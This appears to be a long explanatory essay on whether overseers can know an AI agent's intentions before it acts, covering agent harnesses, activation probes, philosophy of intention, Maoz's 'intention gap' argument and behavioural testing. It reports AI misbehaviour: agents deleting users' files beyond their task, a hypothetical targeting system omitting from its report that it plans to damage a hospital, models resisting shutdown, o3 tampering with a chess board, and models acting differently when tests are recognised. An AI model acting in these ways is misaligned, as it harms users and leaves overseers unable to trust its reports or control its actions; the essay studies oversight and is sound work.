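# Whether humans can know what an AI agent intends before it acts

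## What an intention is, and what can be seen of an AI agent before it acts

An AI agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that chooses and carries out actions through software tools instead of only answering questions. Agents edit files, run programs and search the web, often in hundreds of small steps. Some of those steps can't be undone, so many products require a person to approve an action before the agent carries it out. That person usually sees only a short request to run a command. Computer scientists, neuroscientists and philosophers now ask whether anyone could see more and know what an agent intends before it acts, but they disagree even on whether agents have intentions. Here, *intention* means what an agent is set on doing and its purpose in doing it. Using the word for a machine does not take a side in that dispute.

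### From prompt to action

A language model by itself only continues text. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), computes how probable each possible next token is, adds a likely one to the sequence, and repeats the process on the longer sequence (Millière and Buckner, *The Philosophy of Language Models*, 2026).

Developers turn such a model into an agent by wrapping it in a second program, the harness. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses this word for the tools, the memory handling and the execution environment around the model. The model cannot open a file itself, so it writes a tool call, a piece of text in a fixed format that names a tool and what to apply it to. The harness then opens the file and adds its contents to the text that the model processes next.

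Suppose a researcher whose disk is nearly full asks an agent to free some space. The harness passes the request to the model with standing instructions and a list of tools. The model first outputs a command to list the largest folders. The harness runs it and returns the listing, the model outputs another command, and the cycle repeats until the model gives an answer without a tool call. According to Anthropic's documentation, a quick question takes two or three turns of this loop and a complex job takes dozens of tool calls. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a study of how coding agents damage files, describes the same cycle and compares six major harnesses that run it.

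Many models also write out some reasoning, called chain of thought, before they answer or call a tool. They generate it token by token, like the rest of their output, and it becomes part of their input, so it can shape the call that follows. The company offering the model decides who can see this reasoning. For Claude 4, in 2025, Anthropic returned a summary instead of the full reasoning. On Claude 5 and later models, it hides the reasoning by default and provides a summary if a developer asks for it.

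An AI agent receives a prompt, performs internal computation, writes out its reasoning, and then writes a tool call, which is executed, possibly after a stop for approval. The internal computation continues during the writing because the model runs it again for every token, including each token of a delete command.

### Inside the model

Most language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. Each token enters as a vector, a list of numbers that at first represents the token regardless of context. Millière and Buckner explain that the model refines this vector layer by layer using information from the other tokens, so the vector for "it" can come to carry information about what "it" refers to. Engineers call the running vector the residual stream. Each layer computes something from it and adds the result back, so an early layer's contribution stays available to later layers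 unless one of them cancels it. The model computes the probabilities for the next token from the final vector.

A model's activations are the numbers in the residual stream and the other intermediate numbers that its layers compute. Its weights are the settings fixed by training, which stay the same from one conversation to the next. The weights can hold a general habit, such as deleting without checking. But training ended before the request arrived, so anything specific to this researcher's disk this afternoon must be in the activations or the text.

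An observer can study an agent from outside, by giving it varied tasks and recording what it does, or from inside, by recording its activations. Outside testing needs no special access. According to Millière and Buckner, its weakness is that a model can succeed for the wrong reasons, for instance because its training data contained the test questions. Recording activations requires access to the running model, which outsiders normally lack for closed commercial models.

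The simplest tool for examining a model's activations is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict something from them. To build one that predicts deletions, a researcher would record activations at many moments in many tasks, label each moment by whether the agent went on to delete something, and train the classifier to tell the two groups apart. A common score for a probe is AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A high score shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers have to alter the activations. In one experiment that Millière and Buckner cite, erasing information about singular and plural from a model's activations made it worse at matching verbs to their subjects.

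Steering also interferes with the model, in this case to change its behaviour. The experimenter adds a chosen direction, which is a list of numbers, to the activations while the model runs. One way to get a direction is to average the activations that precede deletions, average those that precede other calls, and take the difference. Probes and steering directions both depend on the labels used to make them. A classifier fitted to separate deletions from other calls has learned something about deletions, but nothing yet about the reasons for them.

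### What an intention is

The modern philosophy of intention starts with reasons. In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) defined intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. The question doesn't apply if the person answers "I did not know I was doing that" or if the movement was involuntary, but it still applies if the answer is "For no particular reason." In Anscombe's best-known example, a man working a pump is repeatedly asked "Why?" He is moving his arm to pump water, pumping water to replenish the supply of a house, and replenishing the supply to poison the people inside. Each answer gives an intention in the action as the previous answer described it. Thompson (1998) points out in an encyclopedia article that the questions run from means to end, the reverse of the order in which the man reasons.

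Explaining why an agent acted is different from describing the mechanism that produced the action. In their 2025 workshop paper *Conceptualizing Agency*, Zhang and Varshney give the example of a man sketching a robot. Someone who asks why he is doing it expects to hear about his goals, and a description of his neurons and muscles would be no use. They argue that, similarly, one could understand precisely how a model processes its data and still not know why it acted, in any sense that connects with human purposes.

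In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) starts from the fact that people decide in advance what they will do. On his account, an intention is typically part of a plan, and it has to meet demands that a desire does not. Someone can want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today while knowing there is time for only one, but it would be irrational to intend both. Intentions also prompt further reasoning, as when a runner who intends to reach the track by nine starts working out how to get there. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), Bratman later added that people tend to keep their intentions without reconsidering them, which is the sense in which an intention is a commitment.

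Bratman distinguishes a future-directed intention, such as to start the car later today, from a present-directed one, such as to start it now. In the full-disk example, a note in the agent's first turn that it will clear the oldest folders once it has the listing looks like a future-directed intention. Whatever state immediately precedes the delete command could be a present-directed one. A method that detects one kind could miss the other.

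Bratman and Anscombe also differ over what sort of thing an intention is. For Bratman it is a distinctive state of mind. Anscombe, on the encyclopedia's reading, appears to manage without any such state. She summarizes practical reasoning as an order among descriptions of an action, and sets aside what goes on psychologically. Anyone who hopes to find intentions in activations at least has a state to look for if Bratman is right, but it is less clear what they would be looking for if Anscombe is.

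### Ends, means and side effects

One more of Bratman's runners intends to run a marathon and believes that the race will wear down the runner's sneakers. Worn sneakers are not the end, and they do not help to reach it either. They are a side effect, a foreseen result of an action that is neither its end nor a means to that end. Bratman's sign of this is that the runner gives no thought to *how* to wear them down. (The runner might still wear them down intentionally, in Bratman's view, for instance if they are an heirloom and the runner notices the damage along the way. What someone does intentionally can be wider than what they intend.)

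A good deal of moral philosophy depends on the distinction between intending a harm and foreseeing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* contrasts two bombers who are equally certain to kill the same number of civilians. One aims to kill them to break the enemy's resolve, while the other aims at a military target and foresees the deaths. According to the doctrine, the second bombing may be permissible even though the first is not, provided that the good achieved is proportionate to the harm and, on plausible versions, that the bomber tries to keep the harm small. A reader who rejects that verdict can still accept that the bombers' intentions differ, even though their actions and the results may look the same from the ground.

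The line between a chosen means and a side effect is not always easy to draw. Philosophers describe a "problem of closeness", in which a harm is so closely tied to the chosen means that it seems to be part of it. Deleting a folder and destroying the files in it are hardly two events, so it would be odd to call the destruction a side effect. Losing the only copy of someone's measurements is easier to separate from the deletion, because it depends on whether another copy exists. Observers can also be biased. Joshua Knobe's psychological research, reported in the same entry, found that people more readily call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. Anyone who asks people to label an agent's purposes in order to train a probe on them has to account for this bias.

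### Three questions about one deletion

An overseer may want to know what an agent will do, why, and what side effects it expects. A tool may predict the action without showing its purpose. For example, a probe could predict every deletion correctly but give the same reading whether the agent is deleting a file to free up space or to get rid of an inconvenient log.

What an agent intends to do can differ from what its command will do. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026, and found that the model had chosen a wrong action in 130. In 76 of these it pursued a wrong goal, such as deleting files that the user had asked it to archive. In 50 it stretched the task too far, and in 27 it used a tool incorrectly; some reports fit more than one category. Because these are complaints that people chose to publish, they show what kinds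 of failure occur but are weak evidence of how often. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and wiped the user's home directory, because "~" also stands for that directory. Knowing exactly what the agent intended would not have revealed the problem. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI described a similar mistake by GPT-5.6, in an account reproduced by Willison (2026). He said the model tried to set up a temporary folder by redefining the variable that holds the home directory's location, and then deleted the home directory by mistake.

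Suppose the agent with the full disk is about to delete a 400-gigabyte folder called "old_runs". The folder holds logs of the agent's own earlier sessions and the only copy of last year's measurements. The agent's goal may be to free space, with the loss of the measurements as a side effect that it may or may not have noticed. Or its goal may be to remove the logs, using the need for space as a cover.

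When the request arrives, an observer can read the user's words, the standing instructions and the list of tools, and learn from them what the user wants and what the agent can do. None of the three questions has an answer yet, and the agent may not have formed an intention.

A few turns later there is a record of tool calls and their results, which helps mostly in judging which side effects the agent could foresee. If the agent has listed only the sizes of folders, nothing in its input mentions the measurements, and it could only guess that they would be lost. If it has opened a file headed "sole copy, do not remove", it had the information, though it may not have taken it into account.

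While the model processes the last listing, before it has written anything about deleting, an observer with access to its activations and a probe trained on earlier deletions might get a warning. The warning would answer the first question, perhaps only coarsely, by indicating that some deletion is coming. To identify the purpose, the observer would need a probe trained on cases where the action is the same but the purpose differs. For the side effects, they would need another probe, trained to detect whether the model represents the files as irreplaceable.

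The observer may also see the agent's written reasoning, if the model produces any and the observer is allowed to read it. It could address all three questions in plain English, saying that the folder is old, that deleting it frees 400 gigabytes, and that there seems to be no backup but the user asked for space. If the observer sees only a summary, it might omit the remark about the backup. Even the full text is only what the agent wrote, which may not match what it intends. Anscombe raised the same difficulty about people when she asked whether one can determine one's intentions just by what one says they are.

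The tool call gives the exact command, which is the best answer to the first question that anyone will get before the agent acts. But Zhong and colleagues found that approval prompts show commands and leave out their effects on files. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, yet approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. In the disk case, the approver sees the name "old_runs" but learns nothing about the measurements. The command also doesn't reveal the agent's purpose, since an agent would write the same command to free disk space as to remove its logs.

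Bratman's sign could distinguish the two intentions if the person could see more than one command. If the agent wants to free space, deleting another folder of the same size should work equally well. If it wants to get rid of the logs, it should go on to look for other copies. But the person at the approval prompt sees only the present command, not what the agent would do in other circumstances.

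That prompt may never appear. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the user's choice of permission mode decides whether the agent asks before acting. Even in the mode that skips most prompts, dangerous delete commands trigger one by default, but the user can turn that off too. Automatic approval contributed to the problem in 80 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information to judge by. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes a case from August 2026 that began much like the disk example. The developer Sebastien Guillemot had asked for a script to delete temporary files left by agents, and a test of the script's safeguards erased Guillemot's data folder and a week's work. In 40 percent of the reports where Zhong and colleagues could determine the outcome, the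 user could not fully recover what was lost.

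## The argument that overseers cannot know what an AI agent intends

In April 2026, during the US war with Iran, MIT Technology Review published an essay on military AI by Uri Maoz, a neuroscientist at Chapman University. Until then, Maoz had worked mainly on human intentions, but the web page of an earlier project, Consciousness and Free Will's *The Neuroscience of Intentions and Agency*, had already mentioned AI's intentions as a practical question.

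People who worry about AI in war often ask for a "human in the loop", a person who must approve an AI system's action before the system carries it out. Maoz (2026), in *Why Having 'Humans in the Loop' in an AI War is an Illusion*, argued that this debate is a distraction. In his view the approval is worth little if the person giving it can't tell what the system is trying to do. He used the term *intention gap* for the distance between what an AI system calculates and what a human overseer can understand before the weapon fires. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

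1. Advanced AI systems interpret the objectives people give them, whereas simpler machines only execute instructions.
2. Their inner workings are opaque, even to the people who make them.
3. The reasons they give for what they propose are not always trustworthy.
4. So a person who approves a proposed action does not know what they are approving.

A system that interprets its objective may settle on a plan that nobody had in mind. An overseer could try to learn the plan by looking inside the system or asking it, but the system is too opaque to inspect, and asking doesn't help if its answers are unreliable. The argument also assumes, though the list omits this, that the overseer has no other way to find out, such as studying the target.

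### The drone and the hospital

Maoz's main example is a thought experiment in which a drone must destroy an enemy munitions factory. The AI system planning the attack selects a munitions store as the best target and reports a 92 percent chance of success. The operator sees a legitimate military target and a high chance of success, and approves the strike. But the system also calculated that the explosions would badly damage a nearby children's hospital, so the emergency services would go there and the factory would burn down. It left this out of its report.

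The damage to the hospital is a means in this plan, because it helps to destroy the factory. Some invented numbers make this easier to see. Suppose the explosions alone destroy the factory 60 percent of the time. In the other 40 percent they start a fire, which finishes the job with probability 0.8 if the fire crews are at the hospital and 0.2 if they come to the factory. Then:

- chance of success if the strike damages the hospital: 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92
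- chance of success if the hospital is spared: 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68

So 24 of the 92 percentage points come from the hospital. If the damage were only a side effect, the two results would be the same.

The system might have chosen the store for its explosives and gained the 24 points as a bonus. To rule this out, we need to know what it would have chosen without those points. Suppose a second store, far from any hospital, offers an 80 percent chance of success. The system would choose the store by the hospital at 92 percent but the remote one if the hospital store offered only 68 percent, so it chose its target because of the hospital.

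Whether a system intends damage as a means or merely foresees it also affects what it has reason to do after the first attempt. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) lists the roles that Bratman gave to intentions, one of which is that agents track whether their attempts succeed. If the hospital survives the strike and the fire crews go to the factory, a system that was relying on damage to the hospital has a reason to attack it again, but a system that merely foresaw the damage does not.

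Under the doctrine of double effect, the strike is wrong because the damage is a means, even if destroying the factory is worth a great deal. A critic might reply that the plan only requires the fire crews to be at the hospital, which a false alarm could also achieve, so strictly speaking nobody is using injured children as a means. This reply, which again raises the problem of closeness, seems weak here because the plan gets the crews to the hospital by wrecking it.

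The law of armed conflict draws a similar line. It forbids attacks directed at civilians but tolerates incidental harm to them if the harm is not excessive compared with the expected military advantage. It is less clear whose intention would count in Maoz's example, because the operator knew nothing about the hospital's role and the machine is not a legal person. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue that legal intent has never been a simple report on someone's inner states. They write that courts routinely infer or impute it in contract, tort, corporate and criminal law to allocate blame and manage risk. A court might therefore assign responsibility for the strike without anyone reading the machine's activations. But the court would rule after the strike, and the operator needs to know what the machine intends before approving it.

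### Hidden intention or badly specified objective

The drone's orders did not mention hospitals. A system built to maximise the chance of destroying a factory will use whatever raises that chance, and an engineer might say that only the objective was at fault. The obvious fix is to subtract a penalty for civilian harm. With the numbers above, the store by the hospital scores 12 points higher than the remote store, so a penalty of more than 12 points would make the system choose the remote one.

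That repair doesn't capture the moral distinction, because a penalty counts harm the same way whether it is a means or a side effect. If someone placed a higher value on destroying the factory, the system would go back to using the hospital. To build in the distinction, the designer would have to stop the system from counting any benefit that comes from harming civilians. In the example, the store by the hospital would then get a score of 68 percent.

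Both descriptions fit Maoz's example. A bad objective explains why the system would produce the plan, and the plan still depends on damaging a hospital. Choosing between them matters mostly for how to fix the problem, because designers can only write exceptions for harms that someone anticipated. Maoz's case is strongest if systems keep producing plans that nobody anticipated.

Some evidence from coding agents supports this. In many of the failures that Zhong and colleagues collected, the agent interpreted its instructions badly. But the reports are not evidence that agents had a harmful plan and left it out of their requests for approval. A language model also differs from the planner in the example. In use, it receives a request in ordinary words instead of a single quantity to maximise. Its training text also contains a great deal about why people spare hospitals, although that information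 matters only if it affects the plan.

An AI-guided weapon can kill civilians without having any hidden aim. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) describes a Russian attack on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 by drones that were beyond their operators' control. AI algorithms trained to target fuel canisters guided the drones towards some near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its flight path and exploded close to three people running for shelter, killing them all. Moffett thinks that treating all fuel canisters as targets probably amounts to a war crime, even though the civilians were not the target. Reading this drone's intentions, supposing it had any, would have revealed that it was going for fuel canisters, which the people who trained it already knew.

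### Whether a fuller report would have been enough

The operator in Maoz's example doesn't know that a children's hospital is close enough to be damaged. This is an ordinary fact about the world, which the operator could learn from a map and an estimate of the blast. *Measure what the machine does not what it means*, a reply to Maoz on the forum LessWrong, proposes a separate collateral-damage estimator. Such a tool would not need access to the planning system.

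This would be enough for most operators. Someone who learns that a strike will wreck a children's hospital will presumably refuse, whatever part the hospital plays in the plan. The plan matters more when the expected harm is small. If the building is a clinic with two people on the night shift, an operator might accept the risk to them as a side effect, and so would need to know that the strike's success depends on hitting the clinic.

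A good report could also give the chance of success with and without the damage, next to the figures for other targets. But someone has to think to ask for the comparison, and if the planning system itself provides the answer, the operator has to trust its account.

Everything in the example's report could be true. The munitions store exists, and 92 percent may be the correct figure. The problem is that the report omits the hospital. Every report has to omit most of what a system has calculated, and choosing what to include takes a sense of what the reader would care about. A planner that treats the hospital only as a way to divert fire crews has no reason to mention it. So Maoz's third premise should cover incomplete answers as well as untrue ones.

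Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, is the usual model of a successful human check. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) recounts how in 1983 he decided not to alert his superiors when a computerised warning system detected an apparent American missile launch. Petrov correctly believed that the warning was false, and he didn't need to know how the computer had arrived at it. But he was judging a claim about the world, whereas Maoz's operator could find every claim in the report true and still approve the strike without knowing what the AI intended.

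Another objection is that commanders can't see inside human planners either, yet nobody calls it an illusion of control when they approve a subordinate's plan. Maoz gave a reason to treat AI differently in the abstract of a February 2026 talk, where he wrote that the intelligence of AI systems is "profoundly different from our own" (Chapman University, *AI Epistemology*, 2026). A commander can usually assume that a human officer would mention the hospital, because the officer knows how people regard such things and can expect punishment for hiding it. With an AI system, that assumption needs testing. This is a good reason for caution, but its strength depends on how the system behaves. If years of use showed that a system reliably mentioned such facts, the commander would have some of the same grounds for trusting it.

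The argument is stronger when nothing in the action or its surroundings indicates the agent's purpose. Overseers can estimate the blast and see that it would reach the hospital, but no similar check would tell them why the agent with the full disk deletes its folder.

### Whether the system is still a black box

The essay's subheading reads, "We don't really understand AI's inner workings, so we're effectively flying blind." Few researchers would dispute the first half. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain what neural networks do by finding the causal mechanisms inside them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other organisations, describes what the field has yet to solve. Several of these researchers work for companies that make the models,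 which supports Maoz's remark about the makers.

The stronger claim that overseers are "flying blind" doesn't follow, because partial readings can be useful without a full explanation, as in the experiment on singular and plural described earlier. Maoz's own research on people relies on the same possibility, since the human brain is hardly better understood than a language model. His talk abstract, *Tracking the emergence of intentions in the human motor cortex*, reports that a person's commitment to act can be decoded reliably from recordings of neurons.

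Some researchers go further and deny that networks are opaque in principle. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that neural networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand. If they are right, the opacity is temporary. That would make Maoz's research programme more promising, though it would not help an operator who has to decide this year. Maoz's proposals depend on a similar claim, because there is no point in funding a search for intentions inside a system that nobody could ever read.

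Overseers also differ in their access to the model. An officer with a screen and an approval button normally can't record its activations, and military secrecy adds to the problem. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites the legal scholar Ashley Deeks's phrase "double black box" for the combination of opaque AI and government secrecy. Better interpretability would not reduce the secrecy, and an officer might still not receive a reading that an engineer could make.

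For these reasons, Maoz's second premise is true as stated, but it supports the conclusion less than it seems to. Nobody fully understands these systems, but to show that overseers can't know what an agent intends, Maoz would also have to show that they can't get the specific information they need. Only experiments can establish that.

### What Maoz proposes

Maoz does not conclude that the problem is hopeless. He wants researchers to map the internal pathways that drive an AI system's actions, combine interpretability with the neuroscience of intention, and build auditor AIs to check the behaviour or internal activity of other AI systems. He also calls for funding for this work, and he wants the US Congress to require tests of what AI systems intend as well as how well they perform.

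In the abstract of his February talk, Maoz proposes that researchers start by listing the conditions that a brain or a machine would plausibly have to meet to count as having intentions. Researchers could then develop tools to measure, characterise and intervene on intentions, using the network's weights and activations as well as its behaviour. He expects the work to teach neuroscientists something about human intentions too.

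Others support parts of this programme. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that examining a system's internal processes might help people know its goals and plans. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that the field should examine its own concepts and assumptions, and "intention" is a clear candidate. But internal measurements alone may not be enough. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that methods that label an internal state as a belief, desire or intention by its function face problems in central cases without evidence about behaviour. Maoz wants to move beyond behavioural testing, but he could still use it as a check.

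The case for auditor AIs rests largely on speed. On the Feudal Future Podcast's *AI Intentionality*, Maoz said of AI systems that "a second to us is two weeks to them". That ratio, more than a million to one, exaggerates the pace of present-day agents, which can take minutes over a task. But even a perfect reading of an agent's intentions would be useless to a person with no time to consider it. An article in War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, argues that people in machine-speed systems will bundle decisions together and defer too much to AI recommendations, leaving at best an illusion of human control. The article reaches Maoz's conclusion without mentioning opacity, and greater transparency alone would not solve the problem it describes.

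Global Security Review's *Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) disputes the facts, maintaining that human judgment remained central to targeting in the war with Iran. That may be true, but it wouldn't refute Maoz, whose complaint is about what the people in the loop know. An auditor AI could work fast enough, but people wouldn't fully understand its workings either, so somebody would have to establish that its reports are reliable.

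The proposal for Congress depends most on the rest of the programme. A performance test would record how often the drone destroys its target, and the system in Maoz's example would do very well on it. A simple test of intentions could present the system with the same two munitions stores, with and without the hospital, and check whether it changes its target. Testers would need to think of hospitals in advance and run the system many times, but they wouldn't need to read its activations. To catch a harmful plan that nobody has thought to test for, they would need a method that finds purposes inside the system, and a law requiring such a method would first have to define "intention".

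## Two other answers: test what agents do, or use the partial readings available

Some of Maoz's critics think overseers can manage without a definition of intention. They would measure how often an AI system does harm, as engineers do with an autopilot, and use the figures to decide whether to use it. Other researchers want to look inside the system, but would rather use the incomplete readings available now than wait for a method that finds intentions.

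### Measuring behaviour

The reply to Maoz on LessWrong, which proposed the separate collateral-damage estimator, argues for measurement at length. It describes language models as statistical artefacts with parameters, activations and characteristic failures. On this view, "intention" can be useful shorthand for what such a system does, but treating it as a real psychological state, like those neuroscientists measure in a primate brain, risks applying a concept to a kind of thing it doesn't fit (a category error). A thermostat, for example, doesn't want the room to be warm, although people can talk as if it did.

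The reply still calls interpretability probably the most important applied safety research in AI. It objects only to describing the findings in mental terms. An explanation of a system's reasons is a hypothesis until someone has measured what the system does under realistic conditions.

The reply proposes a chain of small models, each with a single job that testers can score, instead of one large model that handles targeting from end to end. One would estimate civilian harm from current satellite images, another would flag any target whose reference data predate its last confirmed status, and another would check proposed strikes against the rules of engagement. Developers would publish the error rates, and no model would enter the chain unless it did better than the people who do that job now. The reply uses human performance as the baseline because analysts and commanders make mistakes too.

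This reply also addresses the worry that nobody can be responsible for a machine whose intentions are unknown. A naval officer who orders a Tomahawk missile strike is accountable for that decision and has to know what the weapon can do, how it fails and what rules govern its use, but doesn't have to understand its guidance algorithm. On this view, officers would be accountable for AI systems on the same terms.

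That works if the figures from testing also hold in use. Being on a test range doesn't change how a missile flies, but language models sometimes behave differently when a task looks like a test. The officer's figures would then be accurate for tests but not for actual use.

### The Minab school strike

The reply relies heavily on one event. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US campaign against Iran, a missile destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, puts the deaths at more than 170, mostly students. The school shares a block with buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Just Security, an online law and policy forum, describes those buildings as a lawful military target.

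The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a military investigation had found the United States responsible. According to its preliminary findings, US forces were attacking the neighbouring base, which had once included the school building. Officers at US Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. A US official and a person familiar with the targeting told The Washington Post (2026) that the initial investigation appeared to point to the US military. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that relying on such data showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. In early July the Associated Press (2026) reported that the Trump administration had still not directly accepted blame or formally released the findings.

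Much less is known about the part AI played. Klare cites senior US officials who said that the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System, an AI program that combines data and supports decisions, to identify top-priority targets in the campaign and help choose weapons. Futurism, relaying the Times report, adds that Anthropic's Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Investigators were examining whether any AI model or other data-processing program was to blame for the targeting of the school. Officials told the Times that the targeting was human error in any case. None of these reports establishes that an AI system selected the school.

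The reply assumes that a model was involved in the strike. It refers to "the model that helped select that target" and asserts that this model had no hidden objective, only stale inputs and known weaknesses in telling places apart and reasoning about time. The preliminary findings report the stale data, but the rest is inference. The strike can't show that a model lacked intentions if nobody has shown that a model was involved.

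Minab does support the narrower point that reading intentions would not catch every error. If the preliminary account is right, the people who planned the strike meant to hit a military base. An overseer would have caught the mistake with a recent photograph of the site, but not by reading every intention in the chain, human or artificial. Maoz's method would have missed this error and the misreading of "~" that erased a user's home directory.

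The reply also infers that nobody had a check in place for out-of-date information, but later reporting suggests otherwise. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had built-in alerts about old intelligence, and that officials, for "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to verify it again.

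If they are right, something like the component proposed in the reply already existed, and a high benchmark score would not have saved the school. Suppose a checker flags 95 percent of outdated entries, but staff under time pressure skip 40 percent of its warnings. Together they stop only 0.95 × 0.6, or 57 percent, of the outdated entries. Testers who score each component separately would report the 95 percent figure. To measure the 57 percent, they would have to test the staff and the software together, under wartime or similar conditions.

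The human baseline is also hard to obtain. Measuring how often human targeting kills civilians by mistake requires an army to investigate its strikes and report what it finds. Four months after one of the most closely examined strikes of the war, the public had only leaks from a preliminary inquiry.

### What a probe cannot tell apart

The philosophers Daniel Friedman and Eamon Duede also put behaviour first, but their reasons are about evidence. In *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, a draft from May 2026, they examine a common way of looking for mental states in a model. Researchers list the features that define a belief or an intention, find a candidate state in the activations, and check it against the list. For a belief, the list might require that the state is usually accurate, fits with the model's other beliefs, appears across many subjects and guides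 what the model does.

Their main worry is that different states can pass the same checklist. Bratman distinguished believing something from accepting it, which means treating it as true for the purpose at hand. A lawyer can accept a client's story for the length of a trial without believing it. Like belief, acceptance guides action and has to be fairly consistent, so a probe trained on true and false sentences might respond to both. We tell them apart in a person by changing the situation, because belief responds to evidence, whereas acceptance also shifts with what is at stake.

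The agent with the full disk may have found good evidence that a backup exists, or it may be acting as if one does because that makes the job easier. A tester could raise the stakes by adding that the measurements took a year to collect. An agent that was only assuming a backup should then look for one.

Friedman and Duede make a similar point about intentions, using work by the philosopher Iwan Williams on how a model writes rhyming couplets. The model represents a rhyme word, such as "hat", before it writes the line that ends with it, but an alternative such as "cat" still influences the line. Williams took this as evidence against calling the first representation an intention, because an intention is supposed to settle what the agent will do. Friedman and Duede reply that people often carry out one plan in a way that keeps a second available. So the same measurement can count as evidence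 for or against an intention, and examining the activations more closely won't show which interpretation is right.

They propose to study how a model's behavior changes as they vary its training and standing instructions, the prompt, the tools it can use, and how much of the earlier conversation it has in view. They also want the tests to be severe, so that a model without the capacity in question would almost certainly fail. In one study they cite, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked models for their views on questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and had them choose between disposable and reusable utensils. The models then debated the subject or read about it, and answered again. Their stated views changed, and their choices changed accordingly. Geng and colleagues could establish this without deciding whether a model believes anything. The result matters for oversight because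 an agent two hundred steps into a job may no longer act as it did when someone tested it on a fresh prompt.

Friedman and Duede concede that good behaviour in one setting doesn't guarantee it in another, and they regard the slow, local progress that results as a virtue. That may be true for a scientist, but an overseer has to decide about the setting at hand, which may be one that nobody has tested. Their case against probes is also weaker than it first looks, because researchers could train a probe on examples in which the evidence and the stakes vary separately, although, as they note, designing such a dataset would be a research project in itself. Their argument shows that internal readings need behavioural checks, but not that behaviour alone is enough.

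### Scheming and the talking apes

Behavioural evidence can mislead too, particularly when researchers hope or fear that they will find a mind. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Many researchers thought that people would soon be able to converse with apes.

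Then Herb Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, recorded every exchange between a chimpanzee named Nim and its trainers and counted what was in them. Contrary to his initial hopes, he found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without realising it, and that Nim's sixteen-sign "sentence" was a repeated demand for an orange.

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute find the same faults in the scheming literature: anecdotes, missing control conditions, vague theory and overstated conclusions. In one well-known story, GPT-4 tricked a worker on the site TaskRabbit into solving a test meant to keep out bots. People who repeat the story rarely mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. In a study of models playing chess against a strong program, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74 percent of games. Summerfield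 and colleagues accept this as evidence of hacking, but they note that the study's definition of a hack also covered unexpected moves, which may simply be bad ones.

Summerfield and colleagues also suggest a control for experiments on shutdown. In some of these experiments, a model is told to finish a set of problems and then told to shut down. It sometimes carries on, which researchers describe as resisting. Summerfield and colleagues would give the model an equally contradictory but harmless task, such as an order to recommend one dessert along with information that another is better. If the model wavers just as much on this task, a drive for self-preservation is a poor explanation for its behavior in the shutdown experiments.

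Their examples date from mid-2025 or earlier, and they do not conclude that AI systems can't scheme. They want better experiments because they take the risk seriously. Maoz's programme would have to meet the same standard. If researchers train a probe for harmful intentions on staged stories in which a model plays a villain, the probe may learn to detect villain stories rather than harmful intentions.

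### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI has since tried a method that avoids staged stories. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a user message. They had an unreleased model write the next reply, and other models graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about tools. The researchers used the share of bad replies in each category as their forecast of how often the new model would misbehave in that way. After the release, they graded real conversations in the same way and compared the results with the forecast.

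OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covered about 1.3 million conversations from four models released between August 2025 and March 2026. It reports a median error of 1.5-fold, so if the true rate of some misbehaviour is 10 in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 15 or about 7. It puts the largest errors at roughly tenfold, but the full paper includes a larger one for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4 and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many.

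The forecasts usually got the direction of large changes right. In 13 cases, the rate of a category of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. Replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had caused trouble before.

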